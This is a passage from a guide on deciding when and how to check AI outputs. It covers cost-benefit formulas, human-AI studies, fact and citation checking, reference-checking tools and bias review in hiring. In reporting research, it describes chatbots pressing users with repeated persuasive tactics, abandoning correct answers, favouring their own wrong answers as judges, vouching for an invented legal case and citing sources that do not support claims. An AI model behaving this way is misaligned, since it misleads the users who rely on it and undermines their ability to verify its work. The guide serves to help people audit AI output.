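p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

where

- p is the chance that the output contains a serious error
- d is the chance that the checker finds the error if there is one
- L is the loss if the error gets out
- c is the cost of checking
- f is the chance that the checker wrongly changes a sound output
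- M is the loss from such a change

The left side is the expected saving. The office avoids the loss L if the output contains an error and the checker finds it, which happens with probability p·d. The right side is the cost. The office pays c for every check, and if the output was already sound, the checker makes it worse with probability f. The rule assumes that a checker who finds an error also fixes it.

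Suppose a checker finds 60% of serious errors and wrongly changes 4% of sound outputs. A serious error costs £2,000, a wrong change costs £250, and each check costs £15 in staff time. If 5% of outputs contain a serious error, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £60 and costs an average of £15 + 0.95 × 0.04 × £250 = £24.50, so checking is worthwhile. If only 1% of outputs contain a serious error, the average saving falls to £12 while the cost rises to £24.90, so checking loses money.

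Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even error rate:

p* = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M) = 25 / 1,210 ≈ 2.1%

If a serious error costs £20,000 instead, the break-even rate drops to about 0.2%, or one output in 480.

| Chance of a serious error | Saving if L = £2,000 | Saving if L = £20,000 | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £60 | £600 | £24.50 |
| 1% | £12 | £120 | £24.90 |
| 0.1% | £1.20 | £12 | £24.99 |

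The size of the loss can therefore matter more than the quality of the model. If a developer cuts a model's error rate from 5% to 1%, an office can stop checking outputs where an error would cost £2,000, but should keep checking those where it would cost £20,000. Offices also tend to underestimate L when other people reuse a document, as Nithya's colleagues reused her briefing.

The result also depends on the checker. With an error rate of 5% and a loss of £2,000, a check costs more than it saves if the checker finds fewer than about a quarter of the serious errors. Few offices know what share their own staff find, although they could measure both d and f by planting known errors among the outputs that people review.

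An office also can't take p from a benchmark. The AA-Omniscience questions are harder than most office work, and many wrong answers would do no serious damage. It is better to check a sample of the office's own outputs very carefully and count the serious errors. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if an office finds no serious errors in 100 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. That is above the break-even rate of 2.1% in the £2,000 example. To rule out a rate above break-even, the office would need about 145 outputs with no serious errors in that example and about 1,440 in the £20,000 example. Most teams will never have that much evidence about one kind of high-stakes output, so they should keep checking it even if they haven't seen an error.

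The rule uses averages, which suits an office that handles many outputs and can absorb an occasional loss. It is less suitable where a single error could kill someone or bankrupt the organisation, and a manager there might reasonably pay for a check that costs more than it saves on average. The rule also does not account for biases that do little damage in any one output but add up over thousands.

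### How thorough the check should be

An extra step in a check is likewise worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the extra time. Suppose the £15 check consists of looking up the main figures, while a full check against original documents costs £60 and finds 90% of serious errors instead of 60%, with the same rate of wrong changes. At an error rate of 5%, spending the extra £45 saves an average of £30 if the loss from an error is £2,000, and £300 if the loss is £20,000.

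| | L = £2,000 | L = £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The £15 check pays above an error rate of | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Going on to the £60 check pays above | 7.5% | 0.75% |

This gives an office three levels of checking with a reason for each boundary.

The same calculation applies to Nithya's quick look for obvious errors. Suppose it cost £1 and would have caught 5% of serious errors. At an error rate of 5% and a loss of £2,000, it would have saved £5 on average, so it was worth doing. But it would have reduced the expected loss from an unchecked briefing only from £100 to £95, and her mistake was not checking further.

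An office can also check only part of a document. If a briefing contains 30 statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being seriously wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 26%. At £3 a statement, checking all of them costs £90. If only five of the statements could change anyone's decision, checking those five costs £15 and removes most of the risk, but picking the right five is difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject.

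Even a perfect check of every sentence in a text would miss omissions like those Wu and colleagues found, because the sentences that are there could all be correct. Finding an omission requires someone who knows what a complete answer would contain. For medical advice and policy options, an expert may therefore catch more in an hour than someone looking up facts would in several.

Sometimes it is better not to use the AI. In the 5% example, the checker misses 40% of the serious errors, which leaves an expected loss of £40 per output after the check. The check itself costs £24.50, so the total is £64.50. If the AI saves less than £64.50 worth of work, an employee who could write the document without serious errors should write it herself. Most people make some serious errors, so the comparison should also include the expected loss from the employee's own errors.

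### Does a person improve the result?

The rule depends on the assumption that checkers find more problems than they cause. Research on people working with AI gives some reason to doubt this.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something went significantly better. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most involved older systems that give a single prediction or classification.

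A trial with GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, produced a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to work through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

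Later trials, several of them reviewed in *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), have been more favourable to AI assistance. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on managing a patient's care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Two meta-analyses from 2026 found that physicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, although the effects varied and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

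These results support giving physicians an AI tool, but they don't show that a physician should check the tool's answers. Showing that would require comparing the AI's answers after a person has reviewed them with the same answers without review. When researchers compared physicians using AI with AI alone, the physicians usually had no advantage. According to Bokov and colleagues, physicians with AI did not reliably beat AI alone in either the management trial or the 2026 diagnosis trial.

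Wu and colleagues found the same with a much newer model. In their randomised study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. AI improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone. The physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the chatbot on average and often left out its good recommendations. If they had included every recommendation it made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's. The physicians evidently knew things that the model had missed, but leaving out its good advice lowered their scores by more than their own additions raised them.

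People without medical training do even worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do. The chatbots, models from 2024, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers tested them alone. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. They also chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or waiting, less often than the chatbots did alone. Blanchard and colleagues point out that such a gap can come from the interaction as well as from the model's errors.

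### Using AI to answer is not the same as auditing its answer

The participants in Bean and colleagues' study and the physicians in the trials by Goh and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues were writing their own answers, with AI as a source. They weren't checking AI output, so these studies don't show that human checking makes it worse. Bean and colleagues' participants also had to describe a problem to a chatbot and understand the reply, and a person can fail at this by leaving out a symptom or forgetting half of the advice.

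An auditor starts from a finished answer, so if she changes nothing, the result is as good as the AI's. She can make it worse only by changing something that was right (f in the rule). The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study lost good recommendations by not copying them into their plans, whereas an auditor would have lost them only by deleting them. The trial didn't test whether physicians would do better if they started from the AI's plan.

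A checker can still do harm by changing outputs that were right. The checker in the example finds 60% of serious errors (d) and wrongly changes 4% of sound outputs (f). Out of 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5%, she corrects 30 of the 50 bad ones and spoils 38 of the 950 good ones, leaving eight fewer correct outputs than before. The check is still worthwhile because each error she removes would have cost £2,000, while each one she introduces costs £250. She would increase the number of correct outputs only if the error rate were above f/(d + f), or 6.25%.

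A study can therefore find no improvement in accuracy even though the check prevents serious mistakes. Checking also gets harder to justify as models improve, because a larger share of the outputs are already good and the checker might spoil them.

The experiment with conflicting advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* comes closer to an audit, because participants judged advice that the AI had already given. Reviewers who judged as participants did in its first condition would correct 11 wrong outputs in every 100 but change 24 right ones to wrong, because most of the advice was already right. Such a review would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than twice as much harm as a wrong change, before counting the reviewers' time. A professional who reviews a familiar kind of document with the source in front of her should do much better, but an employer shouldn't assume so without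 testing it.

The way an answer is presented can also make an auditor less effective. In one study described by Bokov and colleagues, physicians agreed with diagnoses more often when a language model explained them, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In another, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem.

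There is better evidence on how much the choice of reviewer matters, although it comes from AI systems reviewing each other. When Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's medical advice, the advice improved only if the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work, probably because the mixed teams' errors overlapped less. The same may well be true of people. A reviewer who knows less than the model has little to add, but someone with different knowledge, such as a colleague who worked on the policy in Nithya's briefing, could notice what the model missed.

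### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Even if an employer's tests show that its reviewers don't improve accuracy at all, supporters of human review can argue that it has other purposes. It also lets people appeal against a decision, makes somebody accountable for it, and can help those affected see it as legitimate. Not all of these purposes require a person to read every output.

Human checking is easiest to justify on appeal. An applicant who contests one of Sarah's scores may have information that the tool lacked, and contested scores are probably wrong more often than the rest. If 10% of contested scores are seriously wrong, compared with 1% of all scores, a check in the £2,000 example saves £120 instead of £12. Reviewing appeals can therefore pay for itself even when reviewing routine outputs doesn't. The applicant also gets a hearing and an explanation, which have some value even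 if the score stays the same. But appeals are worth little unless the reviewer can change the result and applicants know they can appeal.

Accountability also remains, but it doesn't depend on anyone having read the output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. If reviewers can't find the errors, making them sign for every output only gives the organisation someone to blame. The organisation can instead put a named manager in charge of the tool, its testing and its error rate, without asking anyone to approve each answer.

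Whether legitimacy is a reason for human review depends on the kind of decision. Many people would object to losing a job or a benefit if no person had considered their case, however accurate the software was. Review answers that objection only if the reviewer really makes the decision. Sarah changed none of the scores she reviewed. If applicants accept a rejection because they believe she weighed their application, they are relying on something that didn't happen. Nobody is entitled to have a person write the facts in an internal document like Nithya's briefing, so there is little reason to check them if checking doesn't make them more accurate.

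An organisation that values these purposes can add them to the rule as a benefit V for each review:

p·d·L + V > c + (1 − p)·f·M

At an error rate of 1% and a loss of £2,000, the check costs £12.90 more than it saves, so V would have to be at least that much per output to justify the check. That is a modest price for giving someone a real hearing in a decision about their job application, but it would be hard to defend for a routine summary that only the office will read.

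## Checking facts and citations

An office that has decided an output is worth checking still needs a method. A fact-check of an AI answer has five steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Rank the claims by how much harm they would do if they were wrong, and by how error-prone that kind of claim is.
3. Leave the chat and look for an independent source, starting with the highest-ranked claim.
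4. Confirm that the source exists, supports the claim, is current and applies to the case.
5. Look for what the answer leaves out.

Parts of this method are older than chatbots. Haverford College's *Validating AI Output*, a guide from July 2026, adapts SIFT, a procedure Mike Caulfield developed for digital literacy. The letters stand for stop, investigate, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. The third step is often called lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check other sources instead of judging the page by how it looks.

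### The procedure applied to one paragraph

Suppose Sarah's employer wants to use its scoring tool in the EU, and a chatbot writes this paragraph for a briefing:

The EU AI Act classes software that scores job applications as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, Article 14 has required employers who use it to keep it under human oversight. Article 4 requires them to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that training reviewers prevents automation bias.

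These four sentences contain seven claims. Someone who checked whole sentences could confirm that Article 14 deals with human oversight and mark the second sentence as correct without checking its claims about the date and who has the duty.

The checker ranks the claims by what the employer would do differently if each one were false. The date and the legal duties come first because they determine what the employer has to do now. The claim about training comes next because the employer might spend money because of it. Blanchard and colleagues list numerical claims, policy provisions, medical guidance and citations as kinds of content that may be more error-prone or have higher stakes. Nearly everything in the paragraph being checked belongs to one of those kinds, so the checker has to order the claims by their consequences.

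The checker then closes the chat and opens the law itself and the 2010 review.

| Claim | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Software that scores job applications is high-risk | Supported: the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses |
| Article 14 has applied since 2 August 2026 | Out of date: for recruitment, it applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 puts the duty on employers who use the software | Misleading: it mainly tells providers how to build the system, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use it |
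| Employers must ensure sufficient AI literacy | Out of date: since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support it |
| Parasuraman and Manzey published a review in 2010 | Correct |
| They found that training prevents automation bias | False: they concluded that it does not |
| Training reviewers is an effective safeguard | Unsupported: the only evidence given for it points the other way |

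A careful checker could still miss both outdated claims, because the official text of the Act as adopted in 2024 supports them, and so do many articles that law firms published in 2025. To catch them, she has to look for a consolidated version of the law, which includes later amendments, or search for changes made since her source was published. For statistics and medical guidance, she would look for a newer release or edition.

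A source can also be real, accurate and current but not apply. If the employer used the tool only in the UK, the paragraph would be about the wrong law. Similarly, a research finding about pilots or a 2023 chatbot may not hold for the case in the briefing.

The last step is to look for omissions. Before rereading the answer, the checker can list what a complete one would have to cover. Here the list might include other laws on hiring, exceptions and transition periods. The paragraph omits EU data-protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions about people, and the partial exemption for systems already on the market by the new date.

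### What a spot check can find

People who are short of time often check a few citations and trust the rest. Suppose a document has 20 citations, and each has an independent 5% chance of being faulty. The chance that at least one is faulty is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If exactly one of 20 citations is faulty and the author checks five at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check 19.

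Finding no fault in the five citations is only mildly reassuring. Each of the other 15 still has a 5% chance of being faulty, so the chance that at least one of them is faulty is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Before the spot check, the chance that the document contained a faulty citation was 64%.

Spot checks work much better on bad documents. The table shows the chance of finding at least one faulty citation among 20.

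| Faulty citations | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A spot check is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to reject a document, but a poor way to approve one. If the author finds a fault, she should check all the remaining citations, because the document may well be one of the bad ones.

The 5% calculation assumes that faults are independent, but they probably aren't. A chatbot may cite sources accurately on one topic and invent most of its references on a more obscure one. At the same average rate of error, more documents would then have no faults, but those with faults would have several. An author who samples from every part of the document is more likely to check the part that contains them.

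Random samples are useful for estimating how often a tool gets citations wrong, but for a single briefing it is usually better to check the citations that matter most.

### Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer

Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is the easiest check but doesn't count as verification in the sense used here, because it compares the answer only with more output from the same model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, and ChatGPT said yes.

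Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responds when professionals question its answers. Walsh's article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that they followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics and other information to support it. If they persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

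The first kind of reply is probably the most troublesome for a fact-checker, because a consultant who asks about one doubtful figure and receives six more now has seven to check. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

This study's findings may not generalise far. It used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and the online-learning researcher Stephen Downes objects that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that kept defending its recommendation was not necessarily defending a mistake. Accounts of the study also differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, and the 72 may be the members of that group who tried to validate the answers.

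Some newer models give up correct answers too easily. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) used 2,052 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. They left out any sign that a person disagreed, so only the argument could change the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, changed 23.4% of its correct answers. When the researchers told it that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, the figure rose to 30.4%. Two open models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B, changed 23.0% and 17.5%, and an older small model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed 97.3%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the rates might have been lower with them on.

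These figures show why it is hard to know what to conclude when a chatbot changes its answer. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. When the user presents a counterargument, it abandons 23.4% of its correct answers and, to be generous, all of its wrong ones. It would then abandon 211 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the abandoned answers would have been right.

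"Are you sure?" is a milder challenge, and models differ in how they respond to it. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tried it and the blunter "You are wrong!" on four models, using 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models abandoned correct answers, while others strongly resisted the challenge, and the models' initial accuracy did not explain the difference. A user who doesn't know how her chatbot tends to respond to challenges can't learn much from whether it changes its answer.

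Haverford College suggests a better version of this check. The user opens a fresh chat, attaches the document and asks the chatbot to go through it claim by claim, correcting inaccurate claims and listing those it can't substantiate. The new chat doesn't contain the earlier conversation, so the model is less likely to repeat an error just because it appeared there. But the model is the same, so it still has the same gaps in what it learned.

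Research on whether models favour their own mistakes is mixed. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as judges of answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. On average, the models were more inclined to accept their own answers than other models' answers, and this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. A fresh chat would not remove that kind of bias. By contrast, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models showed little or no resistance to corrections to their own drafts when software had confirmed that the corrections were right. It also notes that surveys have found no consensus that models reliably correct their own mistakes without an outside signal.

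The two results are compatible because a confirmed correction is an outside signal, unlike a model's opinion of its own answer. If the chatbot in the fresh chat can search the web, its most useful output is a list of sources for the user to open, since the user would still need to check its verdict that a claim is correct.

### Taking a citation as proof

Many chatbots now attach sources to their answers. This makes checking easier, but a reader may take the citation itself as evidence that the answer is right.

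*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to answer from passages it retrieves from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

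The researchers then looked at the cases in which following CORA could change the result.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

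When a citation seemed to support the answer, physicians were much more likely to accept good advice and much less likely to resist bad advice. They resisted bad advice 34.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%) when the citation seemed to support it, and 92% of the time (79% to 100%) when it didn't. The intervals don't overlap, but these rates come from only 48 decisions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

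The comparison also wasn't randomised. The physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously, so her opinion of the answer could explain both her rating of the citation and her decision to switch. Chanda and colleagues call these estimates observational and recommend experiments that vary citation quality separately from the correctness of the answer.

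Even so, these physicians did more than notice a footnote, because they were shown the cited text and had to judge it before they could continue. They were told not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside resources, so they could compare CORA's answer only with passages CORA had selected. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. In SIFT's terms, the physicians could trace a claim but could not look for better coverage.

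Answers with a supportive citation were more often correct. For the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found at least one citation supportive, and 65.8% otherwise. Readers can reasonably have more confidence in an answer after reading a passage that supports it, but about 7% of those answers were still wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did control what people saw. They gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

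| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, although people still accepted most of the wrong answers. Scores were low partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study.

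The best format depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, the AI was right half the time, and people did best overall with sources alone. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer correctly most often with both an explanation and sources, about 74% of the time compared with 69% for sources alone. But they would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

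Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its own answers. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time if the explanation was inconsistent and 16.7% of the time if it was consistent. Rereading an answer for contradictions is therefore worth the minute it takes, but most participants accepted wrong answers even when the explanations were inconsistent.

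Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, and they spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference in accuracy may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

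The two studies seem to disagree about whether sources protect people from wrong answers, likely in part because they used different kinds of sources. Kim and colleagues used real web pages that were mostly accurate, so a person who opened one could find information that contradicted Theta. CORA's physicians saw passages that the system had retrieved to produce its answer, which were less likely to contradict it. A citation seems to help most when it leads to a full document that the AI didn't write or select passages from.

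The number of citations is a poor guide to quality. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites earlier research in which more citations made answers seem more credible whether or not the sources supported them.

### When a real source doesn't support the claim

Invented sources are relatively easy to catch because a search for them finds nothing. Discovering that a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for takes longer, because someone has to read the source.

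Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in reports that AI agents wrote after searching the web. They tested 14 models on questions that required several sources. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

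When the models did more research, their sources supported a smaller share of their claims. As the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a longer report could look better researched while containing a larger share of unsupported claims.

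These figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A language model judged the claims and counted a claim as unsupported when it was unsure, although the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions to calibrate it. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the source may not have been meant to cover. All 14 models are older than the current leading ones.

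Still, the true rate could be much lower than this and remain well above the 5% in the spot-check example. Even at the best model's rate, 20 citations would include four or five that didn't support their claims. Checking five of the 20 at random would find at least one of these about 73% of the time.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted such errors into nine categories. Some are visible as soon as the reader finds the right passage, such as a changed number, a wrong name or a reversed finding. Others require more thought:

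- **Overgeneralisation:** a finding about Twitter becomes a claim about all social media.
- **Excessive narrowness:** a general finding becomes a claim about one special case.
- **Partial evidence:** the source supports one half of the sentence but doesn't mention the other.

People made these errors long before chatbots. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals, which estimated that about a quarter of citations misrepresented their source and about 12% did so seriously. They also give the example of a team that held three focus groups and cited a study as recommending that number. The study had only counted how many groups other researchers used, from 1 to 96. The researchers who did that count later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that about half had turned its description of common practice into a recommendation.

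The focus-group example suggests how to read a source during a check. The checker searches the document for the number or key phrase, then compares the passage with the claim word by word. She checks who or what the researchers studied, whether they measured something or recommended it, and whether they found a cause or only an association. She should also read the surrounding paragraphs and any section on limitations, because a sentence that matches the claim may describe an earlier study or a view that the authors later reject.

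### What automated checkers can confirm

Software can do part of this work. The simplest tools check whether a reference exists by looking up its title, authors and identifiers in publication databases. Demand for them is growing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, and in one in 277 from early 2026.

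Badalova and Mayr tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 that were invented or had serious errors in their details.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Faulty among those it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1 of 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2 of 39 |
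| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 4 of 47 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 9 of 27 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 15 of 66 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but it also flagged half of the sound ones. In a document with 20 references, one of them faulty, it would flag about ten sound references and almost certainly the faulty one. The author would then look up about 11 references by hand instead of 20, which is less work as long as nobody treats a flag as proof of fabrication. HalRef, which was built for papers in one academic format, flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags were no help on this test.

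The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document. The tools' main weaknesses were errors in reading references from PDFs and gaps in the databases. The tools would probably do worse on government reports, news articles and court judgments, which databases of academic papers often don't include.

A chatbot with a link checker can also remove most of its own dead links, though a live link shows only that a page exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), researchers gave models a tool for testing web addresses and let them revise their answers. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the links in the final answers were dead. The figure was 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, which kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

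Other tools compare the claim with the source. Liu and colleagues gave eight language models 1,453 pairs of a citing sentence and a passage from the cited paper. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly classified about 96% of the citations as right or wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 95%. The models were much worse at identifying what was wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect, no model scored above 0.53 at detecting overgeneralisation or above 0.43 at detecting partial evidence.

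The dataset included 160 citations that were overgeneralised, too narrow or only partly supported. GPT-6.1 Sol misjudged whether a citation was correct about 63 times in total, so it must have flagged at least about 97 of the 160. A flag from a good model is therefore worth following up, but its explanation of the fault may be wrong. Models also tended to miss wrong names because they silently corrected them before judging the sentence, much as a human proofreader can.

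This test was easier than real checking. The researchers had selected the passages, most of the faulty citations were deliberate distortions or mismatches, and nearly half of them had no support in the passage at all. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, built a tool that does the whole job, from finding the cited papers to giving a verdict. It lost accuracy at several stages:

- It found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science but 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy online.
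- When it had the full paper, it put the relevant passage among its top three choices 68% of the time.
- On a set of real biomedical citations, its language model judged 73% correctly with passages that people had selected, and 64% with passages that the software had found.

The tool's verdicts matched a human annotator's for 71% of 145 pairs of claim and source from eight complete manuscripts. In most of the disagreements, the tool was more cautious, calling a claim partly supported where the annotator called it supported. It took 11 minutes to check a typical manuscript and showed the reviewer the passages it had used. Finding these passages may be its most useful function, because a person can read three passages much faster than a whole paper. Someone with a library subscription can upload papers that the tool can't get.

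People don't always agree on these verdicts either. Two annotators in Liu and colleagues' study independently sorted samples of faulty citations, and their agreement was substantial but far from complete. When a checker and a person disagree about whether a claim is "partly supported", the checker isn't necessarily wrong.

None of these tools tests whether the cited source is reliable, whether a newer one has replaced it or whether the answer should have cited something else. If the paragraph about Sarah's tool had cited the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a perfect checker would have confirmed the date of 2 August 2026, because that is the date in the document. It would not have flagged that the paragraph left out data-protection law.

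## Checking for bias

Institutions that tell staff to check for errors and bias are asking them to do two different jobs. One person can show that a citation is false by opening the source, but finding bias usually requires a comparison. If Sarah's tool gives an application 62 points out of 100 but would have given it 66 under another name, Sarah sees only the 62 and can't tell from it that the name affected the score.

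A fact-checker can also compare a date in a briefing with the official source, but nobody can look up what score an applicant deserved. *Automation bias in the AI Act* raises this problem for hiring. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must protect fundamental rights as well as watch for inaccuracy, yet they often can't know what the unbiased outcome would have been. It is also unclear whether an employer's reviewer has to accept the developer's idea of fairness.

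### What one reader can find

The table applies the Government of British Columbia's five review questions to some invented examples.

| Question about the text | What one reader can find | What she will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does it portray some identities more positively? | A team profile that calls the men decisive and the women supportive | A reference letter for a woman that is slightly cooler than a man's would have been |
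| Are perspectives or groups missing? | A housing briefing that never mentions tenants | A group she doesn't know the policy affects |
| Does it favour one viewpoint? | A page of arguments for a policy and one line against | A slant she shares |
| Does it treat some perspectives as the default? | Parental-leave advice that assumes a mother and a father | An assumption that everyone in her office makes |
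| Does it rely on clichés or generalisations? | A claim that older workers struggle with technology | Lower scores for older applicants, each with a polite rationale |

The page also suggests consulting subject experts and asking a policy or communications team about balance and tone. An outsider may well notice a missing group or a shared assumption, but won't notice that the reference letter is less warm than another, because they haven't seen the other letter either.

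A reader can sometimes make the missing comparison herself. Jordan, who asked only for findings showing a positive effect, could open a new chat and ask for findings showing a negative effect, then for all the findings on the question. If the summaries describe different studies, his wording probably shaped the first one. But a chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a couple of reruns can't show whether the chatbot itself is biased.

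Measuring that kind of lean takes far more text than one person can read. A single essay against AI regulation could be a response to how someone phrased the request, but phrasing is not a good explanation if a model writes negatively about regulation across thousands of different requests. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests to make 2,490,576 prompts.

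### When the AI recommends and a person decides

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people they recruited online in the US. Participants read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. Of the four, two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All the applicants were fictional men, and the researchers signalled race through names and memberships of student and heritage associations.

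The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could set the level of bias. Each participant first chose without AI, then completed one round with balanced recommendations, one with moderate bias and one with severe bias. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant's shortlist had a White majority.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
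| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

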